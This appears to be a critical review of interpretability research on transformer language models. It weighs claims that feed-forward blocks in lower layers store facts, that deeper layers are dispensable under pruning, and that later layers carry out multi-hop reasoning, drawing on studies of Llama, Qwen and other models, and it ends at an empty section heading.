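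The Ottawa example is weaker evidence against storage in these blocks than the toothache example. A model could store a fact separately in each direction, and Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME edits work in only one direction. In the toothache example, the direction is the same and only the wording differs, which suggests that the edited key depends on particular words. But this result comes from an artificial edit, and the model may have learned the original fact in a form that covers both wordings.

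### Does Qwen rely on attention instead?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test on new models. They compared 17 models, 12 of them outside the GPT family, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the original work. In Qwen 2.5 and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which was larger than that of the feed-forward blocks in the main examples.

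They then restored the stream but held one component at its noisy values, in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. This gave a different picture:

| Model | Effect lost without feed-forward | Effect lost without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 84% | None |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

Early attention in Qwen could therefore bring back the answer, but the model hardly needed those attention layers, while it did need the feed-forward blocks. Choe and colleagues think this test underestimates attention because information can take another route around a blocked layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention markedly reduced that count in most Qwen models,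 and they conclude that attention matters more than feed-forward blocks there.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Zeroing five layers near the bottom can damage much more than factual recall, and the score counts words related to the subject rather than correct answers. The results also don't divide consistently by model family. Restoring early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large too, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

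Early attention brings the pieces of a name together at its last token, but this can't fully explain why early attention matters in the small Qwen model. Choe and colleagues tested the model on 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens, and early attention was still important. They also compared the size of the feed-forward blocks, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary, but none of these accounted for the difference.

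A later replication makes Qwen look less unusual. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In both models, the main effect at the last subject token came from feed-forward blocks in the early-to-middle layers. Early attention also contributed in Qwen, but less. Both studies found that early attention matters in Qwen, but their results differ on whether it matters more than the feed-forward blocks.

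Park and Jo also tested two diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, using text on both sides. Both had the same early feed-forward site, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. One, Dream, started from Qwen's weights, so a resemblance to Qwen was likely. The other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch, so it is better evidence that the site doesn't depend on left-to-right prediction. As in GPT-J, the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing.

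### One fact, several layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines how many layers a model needs to recall one fact. It studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The researchers first looked for the layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" could stop changing. They copied the vectors from one layer into all the layers above it and checked whether the model still answered "German". In their illustration, copying from layer 9 was enough. They then tried to skip layers below layer 9, filling the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model answered "English" when they sent Merkel's original token vectors straight to layer 5, but "German" when they sent them to layer 4. From layer 4, they could skip to layer 8.

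For most facts, more than one layer was necessary, and the last necessary layer was in the early-to-middle part of the stack. The necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that could produce the answer, usually one with more layers that reached deeper into the model. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed at any step the subject has to pass through, wherever the model stores the fact.

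The alternative sets show what the model can do when an experimenter interferes, but the model may not use them in a normal run. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate feed-forward blocks from attention. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own layer.

### Models with a different design

Many recent models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller blocks from which the model selects a few for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues traced facts in two such models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026). The expert block with the largest effect was at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Mixtral 8x7B it was at layer 21 of 32, and the effect at layer 19 was almost as large.

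These positions don't necessarily contradict the rule, because Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last token of the prompt. The earlier studies found the feed-forward site at the last token of the subject, and they also found that later layers matter at the end of the prompt. Lu and colleagues make no claim about where the models store facts, but they show that the effect of even a clearly important block may not come from a single expert. In Qwen3, one expert supplied 51.4% of the block's average effect, while in Mixtral the effect depended on the pair of experts the model had selected.

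State-space models such as Mamba differ even more, because they keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention and have no separate feed-forward blocks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba 2.8B. This is possible because ROME's mathematics can treat any matrix as a memory, which is another reason not to take a successful edit as evidence that feed-forward blocks are special.

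### Verdicts on the component and the position

Feed-forward blocks are important for recalling facts about a subject in new models from the Llama and Qwen families, and in LLaDA. But saying that these blocks hold the facts is too strong, because attention also contributes and neither tracing nor editing shows that the weights of a particular block contain the fact. The claim is untested in mixture-of-experts models, since nobody has reported the equivalent experiment at the subject's last token.

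The claim that facts are stored in the middle layers has weakened further. The original peaks in GPT-2 XL were 31% and 38% of the way through the network, and the studies of new models describe the corresponding layers as early or early-to-middle. "Several layers in the lower half" fits the evidence better than "the middle layers". Recall usually happens there, though other layers can also do it.

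## Are the deeper layers dispensable?

In 2024, two research groups deleted between a fifth and a half of the layers, mostly deep ones, from well-known language models. On some question-answering tests, the shortened models did almost as well as the originals. These results popularized the claim that deeper layers are largely dispensable.

Calling the deeper layers dispensable could mean that they contribute less than earlier ones, that removing them does little harm to performance, or that they do nothing useful. In newer models, deeper layers mostly do contribute less. But removing them does little harm only on certain tests, and it is wrong to say they do nothing useful.

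### Cutting out up to half of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers, from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose how many layers to remove, n.
2. For every block of n neighbouring layers, measure the angle between the residual stream going into the block and the stream coming out.
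3. Delete the block with the smallest angle and join the layers on either side of it.
4. Optionally, train the shortened model briefly on web text to repair the join, which they call healing.

The smallest angles were mostly deep in the stack. The last layer was an exception, and they advise never removing it.

On MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions, the pruned models' accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and only 20% in the Qwen models. So even in these original tests, the claim that half the layers can be removed held only for Llama 2.

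Other tests showed damage after much less pruning. The models' loss on next-token prediction rose steadily as layers were removed, even after healing. In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K's math problems and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

Gromov and colleagues also tested the most literal version of the claim on Llama 2 70B by cutting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU quickly fell to near chance. With healing, the method worked about as well as choosing which block to cut by its angle. So even in a model that tolerates pruning unusually well, the deepest layers were dispensable only after the remaining layers had been retrained somewhat.

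### What a quarter of the layers costs

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the stream (one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output). They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without any retraining. These are some of the results for 9 of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and 10 of 40 in Llama 2 13B:

| Benchmark | Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
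|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 45.4 → 44.0 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 71.6 → 74.7 | 82.4 → 62.5 |
| HellaSwag | Pick a plausible continuation | 71.3 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 66.6 |
| XSum | Write a summary | 19.4 → 0.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | | 47.8 → 41.2 | 55.1 → 50.5 |

(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the larger model on MMLU.)

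The smaller model scored almost as well as the original on MMLU but could no longer write a summary. Men and colleagues suspect that errors build up as a model generates text, while answering a multiple-choice question takes only one good prediction. They replaced the deleted layers with small feed-forward blocks and retrained the model, but this raised its XSum summarization score only to 4.9.

The averages also understate how much pruning hurts performance. Even before pruning, Llama 2 7B scored no better than guessing on two of the 13 benchmarks (33% on one with three answer options and 50% on one with two), so pruning could not be expected to lower those scores.

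MMLU is particularly insensitive to the removal of layers, since a model can evidently become far worse at predicting text and still pick the right multiple-choice answers. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, deleting nine layers left the MMLU score at 43, but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so this is like going from a choice among 8 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 41.

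Men and colleagues also tested the parts of Llama 2 7B's last layer separately. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention block raised it to 7.65, while deleting only its feed-forward block raised it to 12.35. Removing a layer's attention can therefore have little effect even when removing its feed-forward block greatly raises perplexity. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for individual attention heads. Heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them barely changes a model's accuracy.

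### Why later layers change the stream less

In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, so at the start of training all blocks produce outputs of about the same size. Because the stream itself keeps growing from block to block, those outputs make less difference to it in deeper layers.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose that each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. Squared lengths then add up, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L:

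| Layers so far | Length of the stream | Turn caused by the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 7° |

After 64 layers, the next layer would need an output eight times as long to turn the stream by 45°. A model could learn this by giving later layers larger weights, but training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

But a layer that turns the vector only slightly can still be important. In this example, the last layer contributes exactly as much to the final vector as the first. The difference is that all the other layers can build on the first layer's output.

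In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of deep layers to pre-norm. They define the curse as deeper layers contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)". One version of their abstract says the curse affects nearly half of the layers, but the NeurIPS version gives no figure. Assuming that weights and activations are independent and normally distributed, they show that the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The conclusion that very deep layers do almost nothing follows only if the growth is close to exponential.

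Their experiments provide stronger evidence. Removing deep layers from BERT-large did substantial damage and removing early ones did little, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 2. BERT is a post-norm model, which normalises the stream after each addition and so stops it from growing. *Mix-LN* (2024) had already compared two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalise. Deep layers were redundant in the pre-norm model, while in the post-norm model the early layers were the most similar to each other.

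But pre-norm doesn't force a model to neglect its deep layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of the same design in different ways. The conventional model had all its layers from the start. Two others started shallow, and the researchers inserted copies of layers into the middle at intervals during training. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the conventional model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The models predicted text about equally well, but the grown ones solved more math word problems (16.1% and 18.6%, against 13.8%).

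The remedy that Sun and colleagues proposed, which divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number, also has a mixed record. It lowered the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters in their own experiments, but Kapl and colleagues found that, if anything, it made their models rely less on late layers. Growth of the stream is probably part of the explanation, but how a model is trained matters too.

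### What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

Pruning shows how well a model performs without its deep layers. Csordás and colleagues examined what those layers do in the intact model, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Growth of the stream alone would make the ratio decline gradually, as in the table, so it can't fully explain the sudden drop.

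The outputs also changed direction at the same point. In much of the first half, they pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that layers were erasing information. From the middle onward, they pointed partly along it, as if the layers were strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers and on the model's next-token probabilities. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the outputs of later layers, but it changed the probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The deep layers therefore seem to contribute separately to the prediction instead of building on one another.

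In a second version, they skipped the layer only at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. For example, in the text "Anna has three apples and buys four more", skipping layer 60 at "apples" would change the model's prediction of the next word, but would hardly affect how it processes "four more".

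The design partly explains this. What a layer writes at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and a layer near the top has few layers above it. But the number of layers above decreases gradually with depth, while the observed effect dropped around the middle. The logit lens's predictions also start moving quickly towards the model's final ones at about that depth.

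Most of these results come from ten GSM8K problems. The researchers recorded the largest effect across problems, so a layer needed for just one problem would still show a large effect. This makes the weak effects more convincing for those ten problems, but the results don't show what the layers do with other kinds of text.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did the 70B version trained to follow instructions. The effect was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, because its late layers changed the stream more than its early ones. It seemed to start combining information from earlier tokens only at about layer 40 of 64. Csordás and colleagues write that this model "uses all its layers", although its late layers, too, had little effect on later tokens.

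### Harder problems and deeper models

A question such as "Who is married to the author of *Misery*?" takes two steps, since the model must identify Stephen King before it can identify his wife. If it does both steps internally, the second should happen in a later layer than the first, and questions with more steps should use more layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. They used 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The score did not rise with the number of steps or the difficulty level. In individual arithmetic examples, all the numbers in a calculation stopped mattering at about the same depth, whichever step they belonged to.

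Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic learned to use more layers for calculations with more steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem barely changed how it used its layers, so that pattern seems to come from the original training on general text.

They also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. Their linear maps between Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and 14B (48 layers) worked best between layers at equal relative depth, so they conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. They compared only one pair of models, however, and even the best match may be poor, so the larger model could be doing something new that no layer of the smaller one predicts well.

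Even so, deeper models scored higher among the 132 base models that Csordás and colleagues compared on a public leaderboard. Depth remained a significant predictor of score after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the feed-forward blocks (p < 0.0001). They didn't control for the amount of training data, which may explain some of the advantage.

### Three measures of effective depth

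Csordás and colleagues' results suggest a point in the stack up to which layers build new features and after which they mainly refine the prediction. Researchers call this point the effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on it in twelve Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of these were versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. Each model worked on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, a difficult high-school math contest, which gave 36 results per measure. For the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B on HellaSwag, the three measures came out like this:

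| The effective depth is where … | Layer | Share of depth | Range over all 36 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it | 27 | 0.58 | 0.56–0.75, plus one of 0.43 |
| The logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 40 | 0.85 | 0.75–0.95, plus one of 0.07 |
| The overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 30% | 45 | 0.96 | 0.86–0.97 |

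About 20 of this model's 48 layers come after the effective depth by the first measure, but only two do by the last. The measures detect different events, since layers can start reinforcing the stream long before the output matrix can produce a good prediction from it. The cut-offs of one half and 30% are also arbitrary, and a lower cut-off for overlap could only reduce the effective depth. The stray result of 0.07 puts the effective depth of a 28-layer model at layer 1, while token overlap puts it at layer 23 for the same model and task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two lens measures are somewhat unstable.

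A claim such as "this model uses 60% of its depth" is therefore meaningful only if the measure is given. Comparisons that use a single measure are more useful. For example, reasoning-trained models had about the same effective depth as the models they came from, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more steps rather than using more layers per token.

Harder tasks made no consistent difference to effective depth either. By the first measure, the instruction-tuned 14B model had an effective depth of 27 on HellaSwag, 32 on GSM8K and 30 on the much harder AIME. Hu and colleagues report that effective depth stays a constant share of total layers as models grow. That holds for the first measure, but by token overlap the share rose from 0.86–0.89 in the smallest models to 0.92–0.97 in the largest.

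They didn't remove the layers above any of these depths, so effective depth can't establish that those layers are dispensable.

### Removing layers from newer models

Sun and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which the 2024 pruning studies had not tested. For many layers beyond the 18th, the removal had little effect on MMLU scores. This is a mild test, because much of the damage to Llama 2 did not show up in its MMLU scores, and a model that can lose any one of several layers can't necessarily lose them all at once.

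Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, used perplexity instead, on the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, and compared ways of choosing which layers to remove. One way looks for layers whose activations resemble each other. Another exchanges two layers and checks how much the model's predictions change:

| Layers removed | Chosen by similar activations | Chosen by exchanging layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perplexity up 9.6% | Perplexity up 2.5% |
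| 3 | Perplexity up 24.3% | Perplexity up 10.2% |

The exchange test identified a layer halfway up the stack as the safest single layer to remove, and the similarity test identified a lower one. Even with the better method, removing three of 36 layers noticeably degraded the model. Copying one layer's weights over another's, instead of exchanging them, was a much worse guide to pruning in Qwen3 8B but an equally good one in Llama 3.1 8B. So whether a layer looks redundant depends on both the test and the model.

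### Removable and still useful

A layer can be useful even if removing it does little harm. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most middle layers make similar, slightly noisy improvements to the prediction, and that the errors in these improvements partly cancel. In an average of 40 independent estimates, dropping one raises the expected squared error by only 2.6%, but dropping half doubles it.

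The researchers fitted a formula to about 200 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The depth-dependent part of the loss in this formula shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3), as averaging would predict. Other processes also give such a curve, and the researchers chose averaging as the explanation partly because small artificial networks behaved similarly.

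In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. According to their results table, all 12 layers were effective in the 12-layer model and 18 were effective in the 32-layer model, although the text gives the figure for the 12-layer model as only 75%. Perplexity still improved with every increase in depth, from 13.72 at 12 layers to 13.47 at 32.

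But the deeper models also had more parameters. When Muhtar and colleagues held the parameter count at 1.2 billion, going from 16 to 32 layers lowered average accuracy by half a point. Changes to the design and training more than made up for this. One change was a mixture-of-experts design, which raised the share of effective layers from 81% to 94% in a separate comparison. Estimates of wasted depth based on older, dense models may therefore be too high for many current models.

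Adding layers to a standard pre-norm model does seem to stop helping at some depth. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), these models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, though the 512-layer result comes from a single run. A depth of 256 layers is more than three times that of Llama 3.1 70B.

In most newer pre-norm models, deeper layers still contribute less than earlier ones, measured by either how much they change the residual stream or how much information they supply to later tokens. Qwen 3 32B is an exception on the first measure. The claim that deeper layers can be removed has weakened. It holds for multiple-choice exams, but the extent varies widely between model families, and the model often has to be retrained. The tests on Qwen3 removed only a few layers. The claim that deeper layers do nothing useful failed, since skipping them in Llama 3.1 70B changes the next-token prediction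 about as much as skipping earlier ones.

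## Do the later layers do the reasoning?

When researchers pruned deep layers from Llama 2 70B, its math scores fell well before its scores on multiple-choice exams did. That fits the popular claim that a model's later layers do its reasoning. The transformer's architecture also gives a reason to believe the claim, but only when the model answers immediately, because a model that writes out its reasoning can feed each intermediate result back into its lowest layers.

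Experiments in which models answer immediately support a weaker version of the claim. The second step of reasoning usually happens in a higher layer than the first, but often no higher than the middle of the stack. When models write out their reasoning, the layers that matter most are at very different depths.

### Why a second step should come later

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of the birth country of Pelé is". Unless it has memorised the answer as a unit, it must find Brazil before it can find Brasília. Researchers call each lookup a hop and Brazil the bridge entity.

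In a single run through the layers (a forward pass), a block can use only what earlier blocks have written. So if the capital lookup takes "Brazil" as input, it must happen after the blocks that produced "Brazil", usually in a higher layer.

This argument is sound, but it only establishes the order of the two steps. A model with 80 layers could find Brazil at layer 3 and Brasília at layer 6 without using any late layers. The argument also assumes that the model uses the bridge entity, Brazil. If the training text often mentioned Pelé near Brasília, the model might complete the sentence from that association alone.

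### A two-hop question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they dropped any question the model could answer from part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", and sampled a few hundred of the rest.

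To find out which entity a vector contains, they used a method called Patchscopes. It takes a prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder with the vector. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector counts as containing him.

On their averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the Pelé prompt would go through the model roughly like this:

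1. By about layer 9, the vector at "Pelé" contains Brazil. The words "birth country of" come before the name, so attention can bring them in.
2. At about layer 10, information about Brazil starts to reach the last token, "is".
3. By about layer 14, the vector at "is" contains Brasília.
4. At about layers 27 and 28, attention and feed-forward blocks start writing outputs in which "Brasília" is the top token.

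These averages cover only the cases in which the methods found anything. Among correct answers, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the first position in 46% of cases and the final answer at the last position in 74%. The other models showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Relative depth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 44% |
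| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 38% |

Biran and colleagues write that the model solves the second hop in its later layers. Those layers are later than the ones that solve the first hop, but in every model the answer was readable, on average, by about the middle layer.

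Patchscopes shows only what a vector contains. To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, the researchers also blocked attention from the first position to the last across seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They report this test together with two readouts, and in 78–97% of correct answers, at least one of the three detected information moving between the positions, mostly in the middle layers.

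### Sending the result back down

Models often answer the question about each fact correctly but still fail the combined question. Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time such a model has identified Brazil, it has already passed the layers that could look up the capital. They tested this by back-patching, which copies a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position and continues the computation from there. This fixed 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

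If the explanation is right, higher layers do the second lookup because the first result arrives late, not because they are better at reasoning, and lower layers might do it more reliably. But the study counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be due to luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

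An experiment with a small model shows how upper layers could come to lack the facts they need. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact came from the group used in those training questions. Otherwise it failed, although it had learned both facts and had formed the bridge entity by layer 5.

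The researchers think the lower layers can look up a single fact on their own, so the upper layers only learn to turn the result into an output. When they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the same layers processed the question twice, the model could answer every type of question. This doesn't show where a large model does its second lookup, but the failure closely resembles the one that back-patching repairs.

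### Answers that skip the steps

Models also don't always take the two-step route. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. The singer is Stevie Wonder. Naming "Superstition" instead of another song made "Stevie" easier to read from the model's later layers in about 70% of cases. Artificially strengthening that signal brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

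The evidence for two-step reasoning varied widely between types of question. It appeared in more than 80% of cases for up to 23% of the 52 types. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

In Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues found the strongest signal for the first hop at layer 31, close to the top, while Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity by layer 9 on average. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which often works poorly in early layers, so layer 31 may be where the lens works best rather than where the model finds the singer.

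On questions with more hops, the expected order can reverse, with the final answer becoming readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entities. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 10.1 on average, after the bridge entity at layer 4.6. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

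The model can't have derived an answer at layer 4 from a result it reached at layer 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a long question can make the answer available early, as a kind of intuition. They then replaced early activations near the end of the prompt with damaged ones. In GPT-J, this hurt the answer more than the same damage at the subject did, but in Llama 3 it hurt much less. So Llama 3 may contain an early guess without relying on it much.

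These shortcuts may help explain why Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use more of their depth for questions with more hops.

### Logic and arithmetic in a single pass

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses the relative order of processing stages rather than fixed layer numbers. The researchers gave Qwen3 8B prompts made up of some facts, a logical expression and a query. At each layer, they replaced the outputs for one part with an average, which removes that part's specific information. Removing the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. In a second arrangement of the prompt, the three stages moved closer together.

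For arithmetic, the claim about upper layers rests largely on older work. Wang and colleagues trace it to two 2023 studies, one of arithmetic by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan and one of multi-step reasoning by Hou and colleagues. Both predate Llama 3 and Qwen3, so neither tested the claim on those models.

A fine-tuning experiment also seems to support the claim. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) trained a 32-layer Phi-3 model on a misleading rule with some layers frozen. When the deep layers were frozen, the model still learned the rule in the form it was trained on but mostly failed to apply it to word problems, with a gap of up to 80% between the two. Freezing the shallow layers instead hurt performance on both by similar amounts.

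The paper concludes that deep layers are especially responsible for reasoning. But the experiment shows which layers have to change for a new rule to carry over, and these may not be the layers where the model normally applies the rule. Frozen deep layers may keep pushing the output towards the old answer. There was a similar mismatch for facts, between the layers that tracing identified and the layers where editing worked best.

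### What changes when the model writes its steps

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For the Pelé question, the model might write "Pelé was born in Brazil. The capital of Brazil is". "Brazil" is now a token in the text, so it enters at the first layer, and the next prediction can use every layer to look up the capital. Writing out the intermediate result does much the same thing as back-patching, which sends a result down to the lower layers by hand.

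Later steps therefore no longer have to happen in later layers. The same layers could find Brazil in one pass and Brasília in another, and a chain of a hundred steps needs no more layers than a chain of two. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that reasoning-trained models had about the same effective depth as the models they came from. The old argument still applies to the computation of each token. For example, to write the result of 120 / 0.4, a model that doesn't break the division down further has to compute at least the first digit in one pass.

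### The same exam, scored in two ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU's exam questions. Under likelihood scoring, which counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, removing a layer did serious damage only near the bottom of the stack. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

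Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text. But the questions were the same, so the results don't separate reasoning from the ability to write a usable answer. Llama 2 7B had likewise lost the ability to summarize after pruning but kept its MMLU score.

Other tasks scored by likelihood depended mainly on the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On HellaSwag's everyday scenes, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3, while removing middle or late layers had almost no effect. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, removing middle layers also lowered accuracy, but the largest loss was only 0.06 on the standard measure.

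When the model had to find the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing a later layer left it nearly perfect. This is weak evidence that early layers specialise in retrieval, because removing the first layers damages almost everything a model does. The older Llama 1 7B also lost accuracy when some middle layers were removed, and pruning single attention heads at layer 8 lowered its accuracy by up to 0.05.

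### Which layers matter for written-out math

For reasoning, Song and colleagues used GSM8K, which the models solved in writing. Qwen3 8B lost more than half of the available accuracy points when certain single layers were missing, with layers 6, 23 and 35 among the worst. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, ran a similar test on GSM8K and a set of harder math problems. Leaving aside the first layers, whose removal can stop a model from writing coherent text, these layers stood out:

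| Study | Model | Most damaging layers to remove | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 36 layers | 6, 23 and 35 | 19%, 67% and 100% |
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, 28 layers | 23 | 86% |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | 15 and 18 | 50% and 59% |

(The layer numbers start at 0, so layer 35 of Qwen3 8B is its last.)

Only Qwen2.5 7B fits the claim well. In Qwen3 8B, layer 6 is in the bottom fifth of the stack. Layer 35 is late, but it is the last layer and prepares the output for every task, so damaging it reveals little about reasoning. Song and colleagues found that removing single heads in layer 35 could lower accuracy by about 0.6, but they tested those heads only on GSM8K. That leaves layer 23, two thirds of the way up, as possible support for the claim.

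Nepal and colleagues also compare math with trivia questions. Removing a critical layer lowered math accuracy by 60–80%, while removing any single layer lowered trivia accuracy by at most 10–30%. Part of this difference may arise because math answers take more steps. If a missing layer adds a 5% chance of error at each step, a one-step answer avoids these errors 95% of the time and a ten-step answer only 60%. But answer length can't easily explain why layers 15 and 18 matter so much more than their neighbours.

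The published examples suggest that those layers might help with arithmetic. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5 correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but it got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 minutes as 4 minutes instead of 2.5.

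In both cases the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong. Llama 2 made the same kind of mistake when Sun and colleagues ran its middle layers in parallel. A few examples aren't enough to be sure, but the critical layers may help compute a number within one forward pass rather than organise the chain of reasoning.

### Does Song and colleagues' summary fit their results?

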